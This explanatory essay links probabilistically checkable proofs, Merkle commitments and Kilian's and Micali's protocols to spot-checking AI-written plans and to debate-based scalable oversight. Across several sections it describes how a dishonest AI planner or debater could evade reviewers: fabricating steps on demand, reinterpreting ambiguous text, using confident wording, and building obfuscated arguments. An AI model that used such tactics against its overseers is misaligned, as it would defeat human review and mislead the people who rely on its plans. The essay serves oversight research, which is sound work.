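Every true claim in NP has a proof that the verifier can check by tossing a number of coins proportional to log n and reading a constant number of places, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and accepts a false claim at most half the time. Repeating the check 40 times cuts the chance of accepting a false claim to at most about one in a trillion. By contrast, Bun (2023) notes in *PCP Theorem, Hardness of Approximation* that a verifier generally has to read all of an ordinary proof.

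The limit on coin tosses also limits the length of the proof. With c × log₂ n tosses there are only n^c possible outcomes, and the verifier reads a few places in each, so the proof never needs more than a few times n^c places. Checking the parity tables takes far more tosses than that, because the three-place test alone uses two for every bit of the answer.

In some PCPs, the verifier reads only two places in the proof. Such a proof is like the colored map, with each place as a country that can have one of many colors and each check as a border with its own rule about which pairs of colors may meet. With three-coloring, a false claim might break a single border among millions, but in a two-place PCP it breaks at least a fixed share of the borders, whatever colors the prover chooses.

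*Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) traces early versions of the result to two groups with different aims. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy wanted verifiers that work much faster than it takes to read a proof. Feige, Goldwasser, Lovász, Safra and Szegedy wanted to show that for some hard problems even approximate solutions are hard to find. *The PCP Theorem* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004) reports that, for a claim of length n, the first group's verifier reads on the order of (log n)³ places in the proof and the second group's reads log n × log log n. For a claim a million characters long, that is roughly 8,000 and 90 places, ignoring constant factors. In 1992, Arora and Safra, and then Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy, reduced the number to a constant.

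Since then, much of the effort has gone into shortening the proof. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and Vyas, 2024) constructs PCPs of quasi-linear length, meaning n times a power of log n, in which the verifier reads two places in the proof and the chance of accepting a false claim can be any small constant. An earlier quasi-linear construction by Irit Dinur guaranteed only some fixed positive probability of catching a false claim. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026) constructs quasi-linear PCPs that also reveal nothing about the underlying answer to a verifier that reads only a limited part of the proof.

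PCPs save the verifier work but add work for the prover, which has to write out the complete argument and then encode every line. "Quasi-linear" describes how the proof's length grows with n, but it omits the constant factors, which are huge. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *On the Security of Succinct Interactive Arguments from Vector Commitments*, call the known PCPs "wildly inefficient." Working systems use a related kind of proof in which the prover commits in several rounds.

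### Kilian's protocol

If the prover sends the whole PCP, the verifier has to receive a text longer than the original argument to read a few places in it. The verifier could instead name the places and have the prover send only those, but Micali observes that a dishonest prover can then cheat with probability 1. In the example with five rules, the verifier asks for the entry at 1011 and expects a 0, so the prover answers 0. If the verifier runs the three-place test, the prover answers 0, 0 and 0.

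The theorem gives no protection here because its soundness condition covers only proofs π* that are fixed before the verifier tosses its coins. Answers invented on the spot don't come from any one proof, since each set of questions gets a different one.

Joe Kilian solved this in 1992 by having the prover commit to the PCP with a Merkle tree. The messages, in the order that Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol*, describe, are:

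1. The verifier sends a hash function picked at random from a large family, so that the prover can't arrive with a collision it found earlier.
2. The prover writes the PCP, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses its coins and sends the results.
4. The prover works out from the coin tosses which places the verifier wants to read, and sends their contents with the sibling hashes.

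The verifier then checks that the opened positions are the ones its coin tosses selected, that each one matches the root, and that their contents pass the PCP's test.

The prover sends far less data than the PCP contains. Suppose the PCP has 2^30 bits, or 134 megabytes, and one check reads three of them and misses a false claim half the time. With 40 checks, the prover opens 120 positions. Each needs 30 sibling hashes of 32 bytes, so the prover sends about 115 kilobytes in all, and a false claim passes the PCP's own test about once in a trillion attempts.

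The verifier doesn't have to hide its coin tosses after the prover has sent the root, because the prover can't change the proof even if it knows exactly which places the verifier will read.

This makes Kilian's protocol an *argument*, the cryptographers' term for a proof that is convincing only if the prover's computing power is limited. The protocol was the first argument whose messages are much shorter than the proof they stand for.

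### The security bound and the rewinding argument

Kilian explained only informally why the protocol is secure. According to the slides *On the Security of Succinct Arguments from Vector Commitments*, by Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, Barak and Goldreich later proved it secure for PCPs with certain special properties. Their bound on the error was roughly eight times the PCP's error plus three times the commitment's error. The general proof took about 30 years, a delay the slides call bizarre.

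In that proof, for any PCP and any cheating prover,

ε_ARG ≤ ε_PCP + ε_VC + ε

Here ε_ARG is the chance that a false claim passes the whole protocol, ε_PCP is the soundness error of the PCP, and ε_VC is the chance that an attacker opens one place in two different ways. The last term, ε, is any small number the analyst picks. ε_VC has to hold against an attacker that runs about ℓ/ε times as long as the cheating prover, where ℓ is the number of places in the PCP, so a smaller ε requires security against a longer attack.

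The hard part of the proof is that a cheating prover may have no PCP at all. It sends only a root and a few openings, but the soundness of the PCP applies only to a complete fixed text. Chiesa and colleagues recover such a text by *rewinding*. They treat the prover as a program, run it until it has sent the root, and save its state. Then they send it random coin tosses, record every position it opens correctly, restore the saved state, and repeat with new coin tosses. After N restarts, they fill the remaining gaps with an arbitrary symbol, and the soundness of the PCP applies to the result.

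Suppose the prover now passes a fresh check that the recovered text would fail. It may have opened a place with contents that differ from the recovered text, in which case it has opened one place in two ways and found a collision. Otherwise, it has opened a place that it never opened during the restarts. If it opens a given place with probability δ, the chance that it does not open that place in any of the N restarts and then opens it in the fresh check is δ(1 − δ)^N, which is at most 1/N. Over all ℓ places this adds up to at most ℓ/N, so N = ℓ/ε restarts bring it down to ε.

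Restarting the prover, which never happens in a real check, is a way to show that a prover whose answers to different questions don't fit a single text could be used to find collisions. Baldelli and colleagues did something similar when they questioned separate copies of a Hangman game.

In the February 2024 paper's example, the prover can perform 2^60 operations, the PCP has 2^30 symbols, and a false claim should get through at most once in 2^40 attempts. If the analysis assumes only that the hash function is collision-resistant, the bound requires 309-bit hashes. If it treats the hash function as ideally random, the committed text can be read directly from the inputs that the prover hashes, without rewinding, and about 160 bits are enough. SHA-256 produces 256-bit hashes, which meet the second requirement but not the first. Whether the factor ℓ/ε is necessary remains open, so the gap may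 come from the method of proof rather than from any actual attack.

The bound also separates the risk of a broken commitment from the risk that reviewers miss a false step. If a program could judge each step, opening 22 of 200 steps would count as a very weak PCP, with a soundness error of 89%. A good hash function adds almost nothing to that error, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from how the plan is written and sampled.

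### Micali's version without a verifier's messages

Silvio Micali, who independently found essentially the same construction, removed the verifier's messages. In his version, the prover generates the coin tosses by the Fiat–Shamir method, hashing the Merkle root together with the claim. A dishonest prover can therefore try one version of the proof after another, just as a planner can with its plan.

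Chiesa and Yogev, in *Tight Security Bounds for Micali's SNARGs*, give the error that earlier analyses had established, for a prover that can compute t hashes of λ bits each:

t × ε_PCP + 4t² / 2^λ

The first part is the chance of getting a false claim past the PCP in t tries. The second is the chance of breaking the hash function, and it contains t² because t hashes form about t²/2 pairs, any of which might collide. Chiesa and Yogev replaced the second part with C × t / 2^λ, where C is at most 12 times the length of the PCP in bits. Suppose the PCP has 2^30 bits, the prover can compute 2^128 hashes, and its chance of getting a false claim accepted must be at most 1 in 2^128. The old formula then requires hashes of 387 bits, and the new one 291.

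The improvement is possible because a collision at one spot in the tree only lets the prover choose between two texts with the same root, which at most doubles its chance of passing. To answer freely at every place, the prover would need a collision at each one.

That is true only if each hash includes its position in the tree. Without positions, a prover who found a single collision between a leaf containing 0 and one containing 1 could use their shared hash throughout the tree, then open any place as whichever value would pass the verifier's check.

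With the improved bound, Chiesa and Yogev calculate that the proof in this example takes 496 kilobytes, down from 675. The verifier reads about 770 of the PCP's billion bits, and most of the 496 kilobytes is sibling hashes.

Micali acknowledged that such a system is technically inconsistent. Proofs of false claims exist, because the prover could be lucky with its hashes. The system is still useful because nobody has enough computing power to find those proofs.

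### What counts as a valid step

Everything above requires the verifier to have an exact rule, which a machine can apply, for deciding whether the items it reads fit together. On the map, the rule is that two colors differ, and in the parity table it is that two sums are equal. The PCP theorem covers NP, the class of claims whose ordinary proofs a program can check in a reasonable time.

In Micali's construction, every claim is that a program M, given the input x, produces the output y in exactly t steps. The ordinary proof of such a claim is the program's history, a list of the machine's complete state after each step. Each state follows from the one before by the machine's fixed rules, so a checker can go down the list and find any line that doesn't follow. The prover encodes this history as a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP). *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* likewise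 starts from a complete record of a computation, in which the claim and its supporting evidence determine every entry.

The record doesn't have to make sense to a person, and Micali remarks that it won't be insightful. It also shows only that M produced y, not that M was the right program to run. For example, a PCP could prove beyond reasonable doubt that every step of the faulty database migration Yang and colleagues studied ran correctly, even though the migration left some tables without their indexes.

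## Does the method still work when the steps are sentences and not calculations?

The dishonest debater who claimed that there are 5 primes up to 10 would lose nothing by committing first. Suppose a planner makes the same claim in a plan tree and sends the root before the reviewer picks a step:

- There are 5 primes up to 10
  - Lower half: there are 3 primes between 0 and 5, namely 2, 3 and 5
  - Upper half: there are 2 primes between 5 and 10, namely 5 and 7

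A reviewer who opens the lower half finds text that matches the root and three numbers that are all prime. The upper half looks just as good. The debater in the original example waited for a challenge before answering, but it could have written both lists at the start. A commitment doesn't prevent this trick, because the planner never has to change its words.

A reviewer who opens both halves sees the 5 twice. The alternative is to make the planner define "between" in a separate committed step that the reviewer always reads. There are four possible definitions, and each one makes some part of the tree false:

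| "Between" includes | Lower half (claims 3) | Upper half (claims 2) | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both end numbers | 2, 3, 5: correct | 5, 7: correct | In the total, which counts 5 twice |
| Only the higher one | 2, 3, 5: correct | 7: wrong | In the upper half |
| Only the lower one | 2, 3: wrong | 5, 7: correct | In the lower half |
| Neither | 2, 3: wrong | 7: wrong | In both halves |

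The planner chooses the definition, so it will avoid the first and last rows. With either of the other two definitions, a reviewer who reads the definition and opens one half at random catches the error half the time, because only one of the halves reveals it.

### Contradictions between two steps

Suppose the database migration has 20 steps and a budget of $100,000. Step 4 spends $60,000 on temporary servers and step 17 spends $60,000 on outside testers. Each step fits the budget on its own, but together they exceed it.

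If the reviewer opens k of n steps at random, the chance of opening step 4 is k/n. If step 4 is among them, k − 1 openings remain for the other n − 1 steps, so the chance of opening both is

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For 5 of 20 steps that is 20/380, or about 5%. The table compares this with the chance of opening a single step:

| Steps opened out of 20 | Chance of opening one particular step | Chance of opening both steps of one particular pair |
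|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 24% |
| 15 | 75% | 55% |
| 19 | 95% | 90% |

Some contradictions involve more than two steps. If each of the 20 steps costs $6,000, the plan costs $120,000, and the reviewer has to open 17 steps before the total passes $100,000.

The planner can make these errors easier to find by committing to a short list of shared facts that the reviewer always reads. The list would give the total budget and each step's share of it, the total time offline, and the meaning of any term that several steps use. The reviewer checks that the shares add up to no more than $100,000, then compares each opened step with its line in the list. Steps 4 and 17 can't both have a share of $60,000, so at least one must disagree with the list, and a reviewer who opens 5 of the 20 steps will find it at least 25% of the time. In the plan where every step spends $6,000, at most 16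 steps can have a large enough share, so at least four must disagree with the list. A reviewer who opens five steps will find one of those about 72% of the time.

The list has to stay short, or reviewers will stop reading it. It also covers only the facts someone thought to include.

### Opening a parent with all its children

Contradictions are also easier to find if the reviewer opens all the steps under the same part. The 200-step plan from earlier has 8 main steps, each with 5 parts of 5 detailed steps. A reviewer with time for 20 openings could open 20 steps at random, or pick 4 of the 40 parts at random and open every step under them. If two steps under the same part contradict each other, the reviewer has about a 1% chance of opening both with the first method and a 10% chance with the second. The reviewer has a 10% chance of opening any single bad step with either method.

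Opening whole parts of the plan can make bad steps easier to miss, because the planner can group them. If the planner left 20 steps blank, 20 random openings would find at least one blank 89% of the time. If those 20 blanks completely filled four parts, opening four parts at random would find one only 36% of the time. A reviewer should therefore save some openings for single steps drawn from the whole plan.

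Families are still worth opening, because some errors show only when the steps are read together. Steps 14.1 to 14.3 count the rows, compare the contents and alert the engineer if anything differs. Each is sensible, but none covers orders that customers place during the copying. Because the planner has committed to the number of smaller steps, it can't add one to cover new orders when the reviewer asks about them.

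*From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes a similar gap in work that an agent had already finished. The agent was supposed to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but never used them to filter out old ones. People had trouble seeing this in the spreadsheet, but a diagram of the workflow showed the missing link between the two steps.

### What a reviewer can check in an opened step

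Suppose the reviewer opens step 14.2, "Compare the contents of each table, old against new." Some questions about it have definite answers and others don't:

| Question about step 14.2 | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the tables exist in both databases? | Look them up |
| Does an earlier step make the copies that this step compares? | Trace the inputs back to step 13 |
| May the account that runs this step read both databases? | Check the list of permissions |
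| Does the comparison fit into the hours offline? | Add up the times |
| Would steps 14.1 to 14.3 together catch a lost record? | Judgment |
| Is the comparison thorough enough for customer data? | Judgment |

A program could answer the first four questions if the planner supplied the details in a fixed format. The last two need someone who understands databases, and two experts might disagree about the answers. These two also matter most, because a step can use real tables, have the right permissions and finish on time without protecting anyone's data.

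### Why the PCP guarantee does not carry over

The PCP theorem applies to claims that a program can check by exact rules, and "a careful expert would accept this step" isn't such a claim. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat the expert's judgment as an *oracle*, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. They point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that can consult an oracle.

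The table of parities from the previous section shows what goes wrong when the steps are sentences. Suppose the planner claims that the expert would accept all 200 steps, and it encodes 200 verdicts, all 1 for "accept," as a table of parities. The table encodes those verdicts perfectly, so it passes every test of its structure. If the expert would reject step 137, the correct table would differ in half its entries, but the reviewer doesn't have that table to compare. The method depends on adding up known rules, and nobody can add the expert's verdict on step 137 to the others without first asking for it. Asking about one step at random finds the error 1 time in 200, just as it would without the encoding.

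*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a proof that, in general, no system can spare the verifier from checking every judgment when the result depends on all of them and nobody can predict them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) says that such impossibility results hold even against cheating provers with limited computing power. A Merkle tree binds only provers of that kind, so adding one doesn't restore the guarantee.

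Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem with a form of debate between two AI systems. Under certain assumptions, the person needs to make only a fixed number of judgments, however long the reasoning is, because the opponent points to the wrong step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also models the procedure as a plan in ordinary language whose steps involve asking a person questions. In the database example, a rival system could read all 200 committed steps and send the reviewer to step 137. But Chen and colleagues object that the method needs two equally capable systems, at least one of which tells the truth. The honest system must also be able to find the flaw, and a dishonest one may be able to hide it too well.

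### Results that survive a few wrong judgments

Chen and colleagues found that one planner and a small random sample are enough when a computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judgments change. If a planner claims a false result for such a computation, more than a fraction ε of the judgments it reports must be wrong, and t random checks miss them all with probability below (1 − ε)^t.

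Suppose a planner sorts 10,000 customer messages by topic to find the most common complaint, and the top complaint's lead is so large that changing 5% of the labels wouldn't change the result. Checking 45 random messages then catches a wrong result at least 90% of the time. Election auditors use the same reasoning when they check a small sample because the margin is wide.

The planner still has to settle its answers before reviewers choose what to inspect. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first sends *checksums*, short values computed from its full lists of questions and answers. Without them, the prover could use slightly different lists for different parts of the check. Guan and colleagues instead restore the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. In their experiment, the judge was a simple program that recognizes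 handwritten digits from six pixels, and the computations used up to 67 million of its judgments. The verifier checked a median of about 76 judgments and had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result.

Few plans are robust in this sense, because a single bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note the same difficulty with contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That protects against a careless expert, but it doesn't make the plan robust.

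### The parts of a plan that a program can check

Some of the guarantee returns if the planner writes part of each step in an exact form. Each step could have, besides its sentence, fields for its inputs, outputs, start time, duration, cost and permissions. A program can then test rules such as "no step reads a table before another step has created it" or "the website is offline for at most six hours in total."

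A program can read the fields of all 200 steps in a fraction of a second, so these checks don't need a PCP or even a sample. The program finds a double-spent budget every time. It would also catch the earlier contradiction between steps 14 and 15 over how long the website is offline, provided both steps state their times in the fields.

Proof systems are useful when a check takes a lot of computation or the data is private. Suppose the planner reports that its comparison program ran for ten hours on a test copy and found no differences. This is a claim about a program's output, so the planner could in principle prove it without the reviewer repeating the run or seeing customer data.

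A step's fields can contradict its sentence. A step might read "tidy up the old tables", which could mean deleting them, while its permission field lists only the right to read them. If the software that carries out the plan grants each step only the permissions in its committed field, any attempt to delete the tables will fail. But a step with permission to write to the new tables could still fill them with errors.

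*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) audits the written reasoning of AI models by splitting it into five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations, and marking which pieces depend on or contradict each other. It sends each piece to a program, a language model or a person, depending on what the piece requires. On 200 samples with known errors, the system judged 72.4% correctly, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of several models. In a smaller test on ten school-level math problems, 15 doctoral students working alone scored 0.77 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The combined system scored 0.89, but only 0.40 when it cut the reasoning into pieces at random or by length. Ten problems are too few to trust the exact figures, but a drop that large suggests that where a system divides the text matters a great deal.

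### How often people and AI models catch false steps

The remaining steps depend on someone reading them and noticing what is wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI-written explanation each and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. The explanations gave reasons for moral judgments about a picture and a short story, and the researchers had planted one error in many of them:

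| Explanation contains | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| A contradiction | 69% |
| An invented detail | 66% |
| A missing step | 39% |
| No error | 15.5% |

Readers who had been asked to look for errors missed about a third of invented details. Confident wording, which a planner can easily use, made them less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 40.5% of explanations with phrases such as "without doubt" and in 50.4% of those with words such as "might" or "perhaps."

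The last row shows a serious problem for spot-checking. A verifier in the theory of proofs always accepts a correct proof, but human reviewers sometimes reject good steps. If they wrongly rejected 15.5% of sound steps and turned down any plan with a rejected step, opening 22 steps would lead them to reject a perfect plan about 98% of the time. Database engineers reading a migration plan would presumably do better than paid volunteers judging moral arguments, but reviewers will still need some way to reconsider a rejected step. Any such procedure also gives a dishonest planner a chance to persuade them to accept a bad one.

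AI models also often failed to notice missing steps. Park and colleagues asked a model five times about each of 50 explanations of each kind. It identified the contradictions in every call and the invented details in 95.6% of calls, but the missing steps in only 28.4%. A prompt aimed at missing steps raised their detection to 90%, but the model then also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

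The experiment closest to plan review is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 214 people received AI-written plans for writing tasks, together with drafts that followed the plans. Three of the five plans had a planted fault, which was a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to name an assumption behind a step, another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

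People who named assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered only the what-if question accepted it most often. No other difference between groups was significant, so naming assumptions didn't clearly beat having no prompt. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, naming assumptions cut the odds of an accurate verdict by more than half compared with no prompt. The study is therefore weak support for asking reviewers to examine assumptions.

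Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much like the list of shared facts suggested above. Twelve people judged whether an agent's answers were right. With the display, they found errors faster, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it. The sample is tiny, but their higher confidence in wrong answers is a reason to make reviewers check the list against the steps and not just read it.

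In an earlier round of the same research, people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer. In another round, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, which suggests that a sensible outline can make readers less careful about a plan's details. In the final round, participants often checked the arithmetic, which a program could have done for them, and missed errors elsewhere.

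In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people could review and edit an agent's step-by-step plans for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Their involvement helped fix flawed plans, but it didn't teach them when to trust the agent, and some tasks went worse because people had edited a good plan. The paper suggests that plausible plans misled people into trusting wrong results.

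*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most errors in the individual steps of models' reasoning never affect the final answer, often because the model abandons that line of thought. A false sentence in a plan's explanation may be equally harmless, but a false sentence in an instruction usually isn't, because the agent will carry it out. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes an automatic checker that wrongly marked one early statement as false and then marked a run of 18 steps as faulty. About 44% of its false alarms spread from an earlier step in this way. If software rejects a whole branch of the plan, the reviewer should therefore look first at the earliest step it marked.

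### Inventing the whole plan in advance

The best argument for committing first is that it makes a consistent plan much more work to invent. The planner has to write all 200 steps before it knows which ones anyone will read, and any of the 19,900 pairs of steps could contradict each other. Without a commitment, it can invent just the 22 steps that the reviewer opens, fitting each to its earlier answers.

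It is also close to real planning. A plan describes things that haven't happened yet, so a step isn't false just because the planner made it up, and it may be a good one. An invented step does harm if it can't work, for example because the comparison tool can't read the new database's dates, or if the planner doesn't intend to follow it.

But extra work is a weak deterrent to a language model, which can write 200 steps of 100 words each in minutes and reread them as often as needed. The model in Park and colleagues' repeated test found every contradiction, and a planner could run the same kind of check on its own text and remove contradictions from its invented steps before it commits. The faults that survive will tend to be missing steps, which both people and models overlook.

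Even if the planner is careless, a reviewer who opens 22 of 200 steps at random sees only 231 of the 19,900 pairs of steps that could contradict each other. If the plan contains ten separate contradictions, the reviewer has about an 11% chance of seeing both sides of at least one. Without commitment, the chance would be zero for a planner that invents each answer when asked and keeps them consistent. By comparison, the reviewer has a 91% chance of finding at least one of 20 blank steps, so commitment is much better at exposing missing steps than badly written ones.

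The method helps least against invented facts about the past. Suppose a committed step reads "The comparison took 40 minutes on last month's copy," but nobody ever ran that test. The planner can write this as easily before the review as after it, and the sentence won't contradict anything else in the plan. The reviewer can only check it by asking for the test's log, which is evidence from outside the plan.

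### Changing the meaning after the step is open

A planner can also change its interpretation of the committed text to suit the reviewer. Once step 14.2 is open, the reviewer may ask whether "compare the contents of each table" covers every record. The planner can say yes to a reviewer who is worried about lost data, but tell one who is worried about time offline that the step compares a sample of 1,000 records. Both explanations fit the committed text. This is also late fabrication, but of a step's explanation instead of the step itself. If a plan contains ten phrases with two reasonable readings each, one root covers 1,024 different plans, and the planner can pick among them as the questions arrive.

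The reviewer can refuse explanations and judge only the committed text. They then read any unclear phrase in the sense least favorable to the planner, so "compare the contents" means comparing only a sample unless the step says "every record." Similarly, courts may read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. Reading plans this way is hard on honest planners, because all ordinary writing leaves things open, and it leads them to write longer steps that take more time to review.

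A milder method is to let the planner explain a step only after others have read it. The reviewer gives the opened text to two engineers, or two AI models, that haven't talked to the planner, and asks each how they would carry it out. If one would compare every record and the other only some of them, the step is too vague to approve. The planner can then write a clearer step, but it has to commit to the revised plan, and the reviewer has to draw a new sample of steps to inspect.

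Exact wording, where possible, removes the problem. If step 14.2 includes the comparison program itself, anyone can run it and see whether it reads every record.

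## Can a planner be bound to details it has not written out?

Committing to every step means writing every step, and plan trees grow fast. If a planner divides a plan into three steps, divides each of those into three, and continues for six levels, the bottom level has 3^6, or 729, steps, and the whole tree has 1,092. At 100 words each, the plan is as long as a novel. A reviewer who follows one branch to the bottom, reading all three steps at every level, reads only 18 of the 1,092 steps.

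A language model can produce that much text with little compute, but working out good steps may mean reading code or running tests, and reviewers would never read most of the resulting steps. The planner could avoid this wasted work if something fixed the content of the unread steps before anyone wrote them.

### A copy that remembers nothing

Suppose the company uses a fresh copy of the planner for each question and gives it only the 20-line database plan and that question. Suppose also that the copy makes no random choices, so the same input always produces the same output. The answer to "Write out step 14" is then fixed, whether the reviewer asks first, last or never. In principle, someone could list every possible question with its answer, and that list is fixed even though nobody has written it.

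Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved a general version of this in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*. They compare two ways of convincing a verifier. In one, the verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate, like suspects held in separate rooms. In the other, a single prover must fill in a table with its answers to all possible questions before the verifier asks any. The two methods can prove exactly the same claims.

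Turning separate provers into a table is easy. A prover's reply can depend only on the claim and the messages that prover has received, so the table needs one entry for each prover and each possible series of messages.

Going the other way is harder, because provers might give different answers to the same question. The verifier starts with a large supply of provers in random order. It sends each question to the next n unused provers and rejects the claim unless they all agree. Fortnow and colleagues define the table's entry for a question as the answer that most of the provers would give. A different answer gets through only if all n provers disagree with the majority. At most two-thirds of the unused provers can disagree with it, so the chance is at most (2/3)^n, or about 0.03% when n is 20.

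The table fixes an answer to every question, but those answers can still contradict each other because the same step can come up in many questions. For example, a question about lost records and a question about delays have separate entries even when both concern the same step. The reviewer should therefore use one neutral request for every step, such as "Write out step 14".

The copies must also be unable to communicate. If they share a notes file, the first can record what it told the reviewer and the second can read it. Each copy should get only one question, because a copy that sees several at once can fit its answers together. Fortnow and colleagues made a related mistake in an earlier version of their paper, where they assumed that many simultaneous runs of a protocol with the same provers behave independently. They later found that this is false and withdrew the results that depended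 on it.

Fresh copies also never leave a detail blank, because they invent whatever the planner hasn't thought through. Separate copies cannot coordinate what they invent, though, so missing planning tends to show up as contradictions between steps.

### Questioning an earlier copy of an opponent

The OpenAI team that studied the prime-number debates used the same idea against ambiguity, in a rule that Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which does not know what has happened in the debate since, and quote its answers to the judge. Barnes told Daniel Filan on his podcast in 2021 that saved copies were one of the things that made the method seem much more promising.

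In the team's fuller version of the prime example, the dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. The debate narrows to the primes up to 10, and then to the claim that 2 primes lie "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks a saved copy what "between" means, and the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim is false. Any other definition would also have made some part of the argument false.

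This leaves a dishonest debater two options. If it settles every detail at the start and answers consistently, the opponent finds the false part and steers the debate to it. If it answers differently at different times, the opponent shows the judge both answers.

A reviewer can use the same rule on a planner. The software saves a copy of the planner as soon as it finishes the summary lines. If the reviewer then mentions a concern about lost records and the planner says the website will be offline for six hours, the reviewer asks the saved copy, which was made before the concern came up, how long the website will be offline. A saved copy is better than a fresh one here if the system keeps the planner's private reasoning, because the saved copy still has any details the planner had already worked out.

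### From PSPACE to NEXP

The team also claimed that cross-examination greatly enlarges the set of questions a debate can settle. They measured this using two classes from the theory of computation.

*PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For example, counting the primes up to a 100-digit number would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the computer needs to remember little more than the current number and the count so far. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proved that a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE with a judge who does only a little work. In the prime example, one debater states the count for the whole range and for half of it, and the opponent disputes one half. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after about 330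 halvings the judge has a single number to check.

This works because each stage of the calculation fits into a short message. If the computer's memory held more than the judge could read, the debaters could only summarize it, and a dishonest debater could reinterpret the summary whenever someone challenged it.

*NEXP* is the class of claims with proofs that may be exponentially long. For a claim of 100 characters, such a proof could have around 2^100 lines, and the memory it describes could be just as large. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of its opponent, saved at the start, for single bits of this record, such as the value of bit 12 after step 5,000, so it doesn't need the whole record. Those copies have no information about which step will be disputed, so their usual answers amount to a fixed record. The honest debater finds a step where that record breaks the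 rules and steers the debate to it. If the opponent then gives a different bit, the honest debater asks the early copies for that bit several times. More than half will give the original value, and the judge sees the contradiction.

Theorists had already found the same limit for separated provers. Fortnow and colleagues proved that such provers cannot handle problems outside NEXP, and Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that they can handle every problem in it. Most theorists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, although nobody had proved it when those papers appeared.

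### What the inventors doubted

One of the team's worries about their method was that a debater might be evasive and never say anything specific enough to contradict. They proposed that a debater who refuses to commit to a claim should not be able to use it later, but they thought a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat this rule.

They also expected training to be unstable. A debater does best if its opponent cannot predict its answers but its own copies can, and the team suspected this game has no stable solution. Under their instructions, judges assumed that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so training might not reward a debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest.

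The most serious doubt concerned the debaters' ability, because the results for PSPACE and NEXP assume they have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which.

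"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" reports that people could build arguments for wrong answers to all the physics questions used in its debates. The debater picks a supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true, argues that it is true and that it implies the conclusion, and then defends each of those two claims in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. This is the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

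Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have ordinary computing power, cross-examination can verify only claims in a much smaller class called *MA*. These claims have proofs short enough to write out, which a checker can verify quickly with the help of random choices. A commenter on their post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this would work, and was close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but that it would give up on checking arguments too long to write out. So questioning copies doesn't let debaters with limited power establish claims whose arguments are too long for anyone to write in full.

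### Debate research after 2020

Later researchers kept the copies but also returned to written text. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version in which debaters question earlier copies of each other and inspect those copies' inner workings for signs of deception. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it whether a statement is true or false. It lists obfuscated arguments as a remaining problem.

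Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) defined cross-examination as questioning independent copies of a model that cannot communicate, or the same model with the earlier messages removed. In their simplest protocol, however, one debater writes out the whole computation before the other points to a mistake. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge has to read. If the computation has a million simple operations, the judge reads only 23 bits, of which 20 locate the alleged mistake and 3 give the disputed result and its two inputs. The debater still has to write down a million results.

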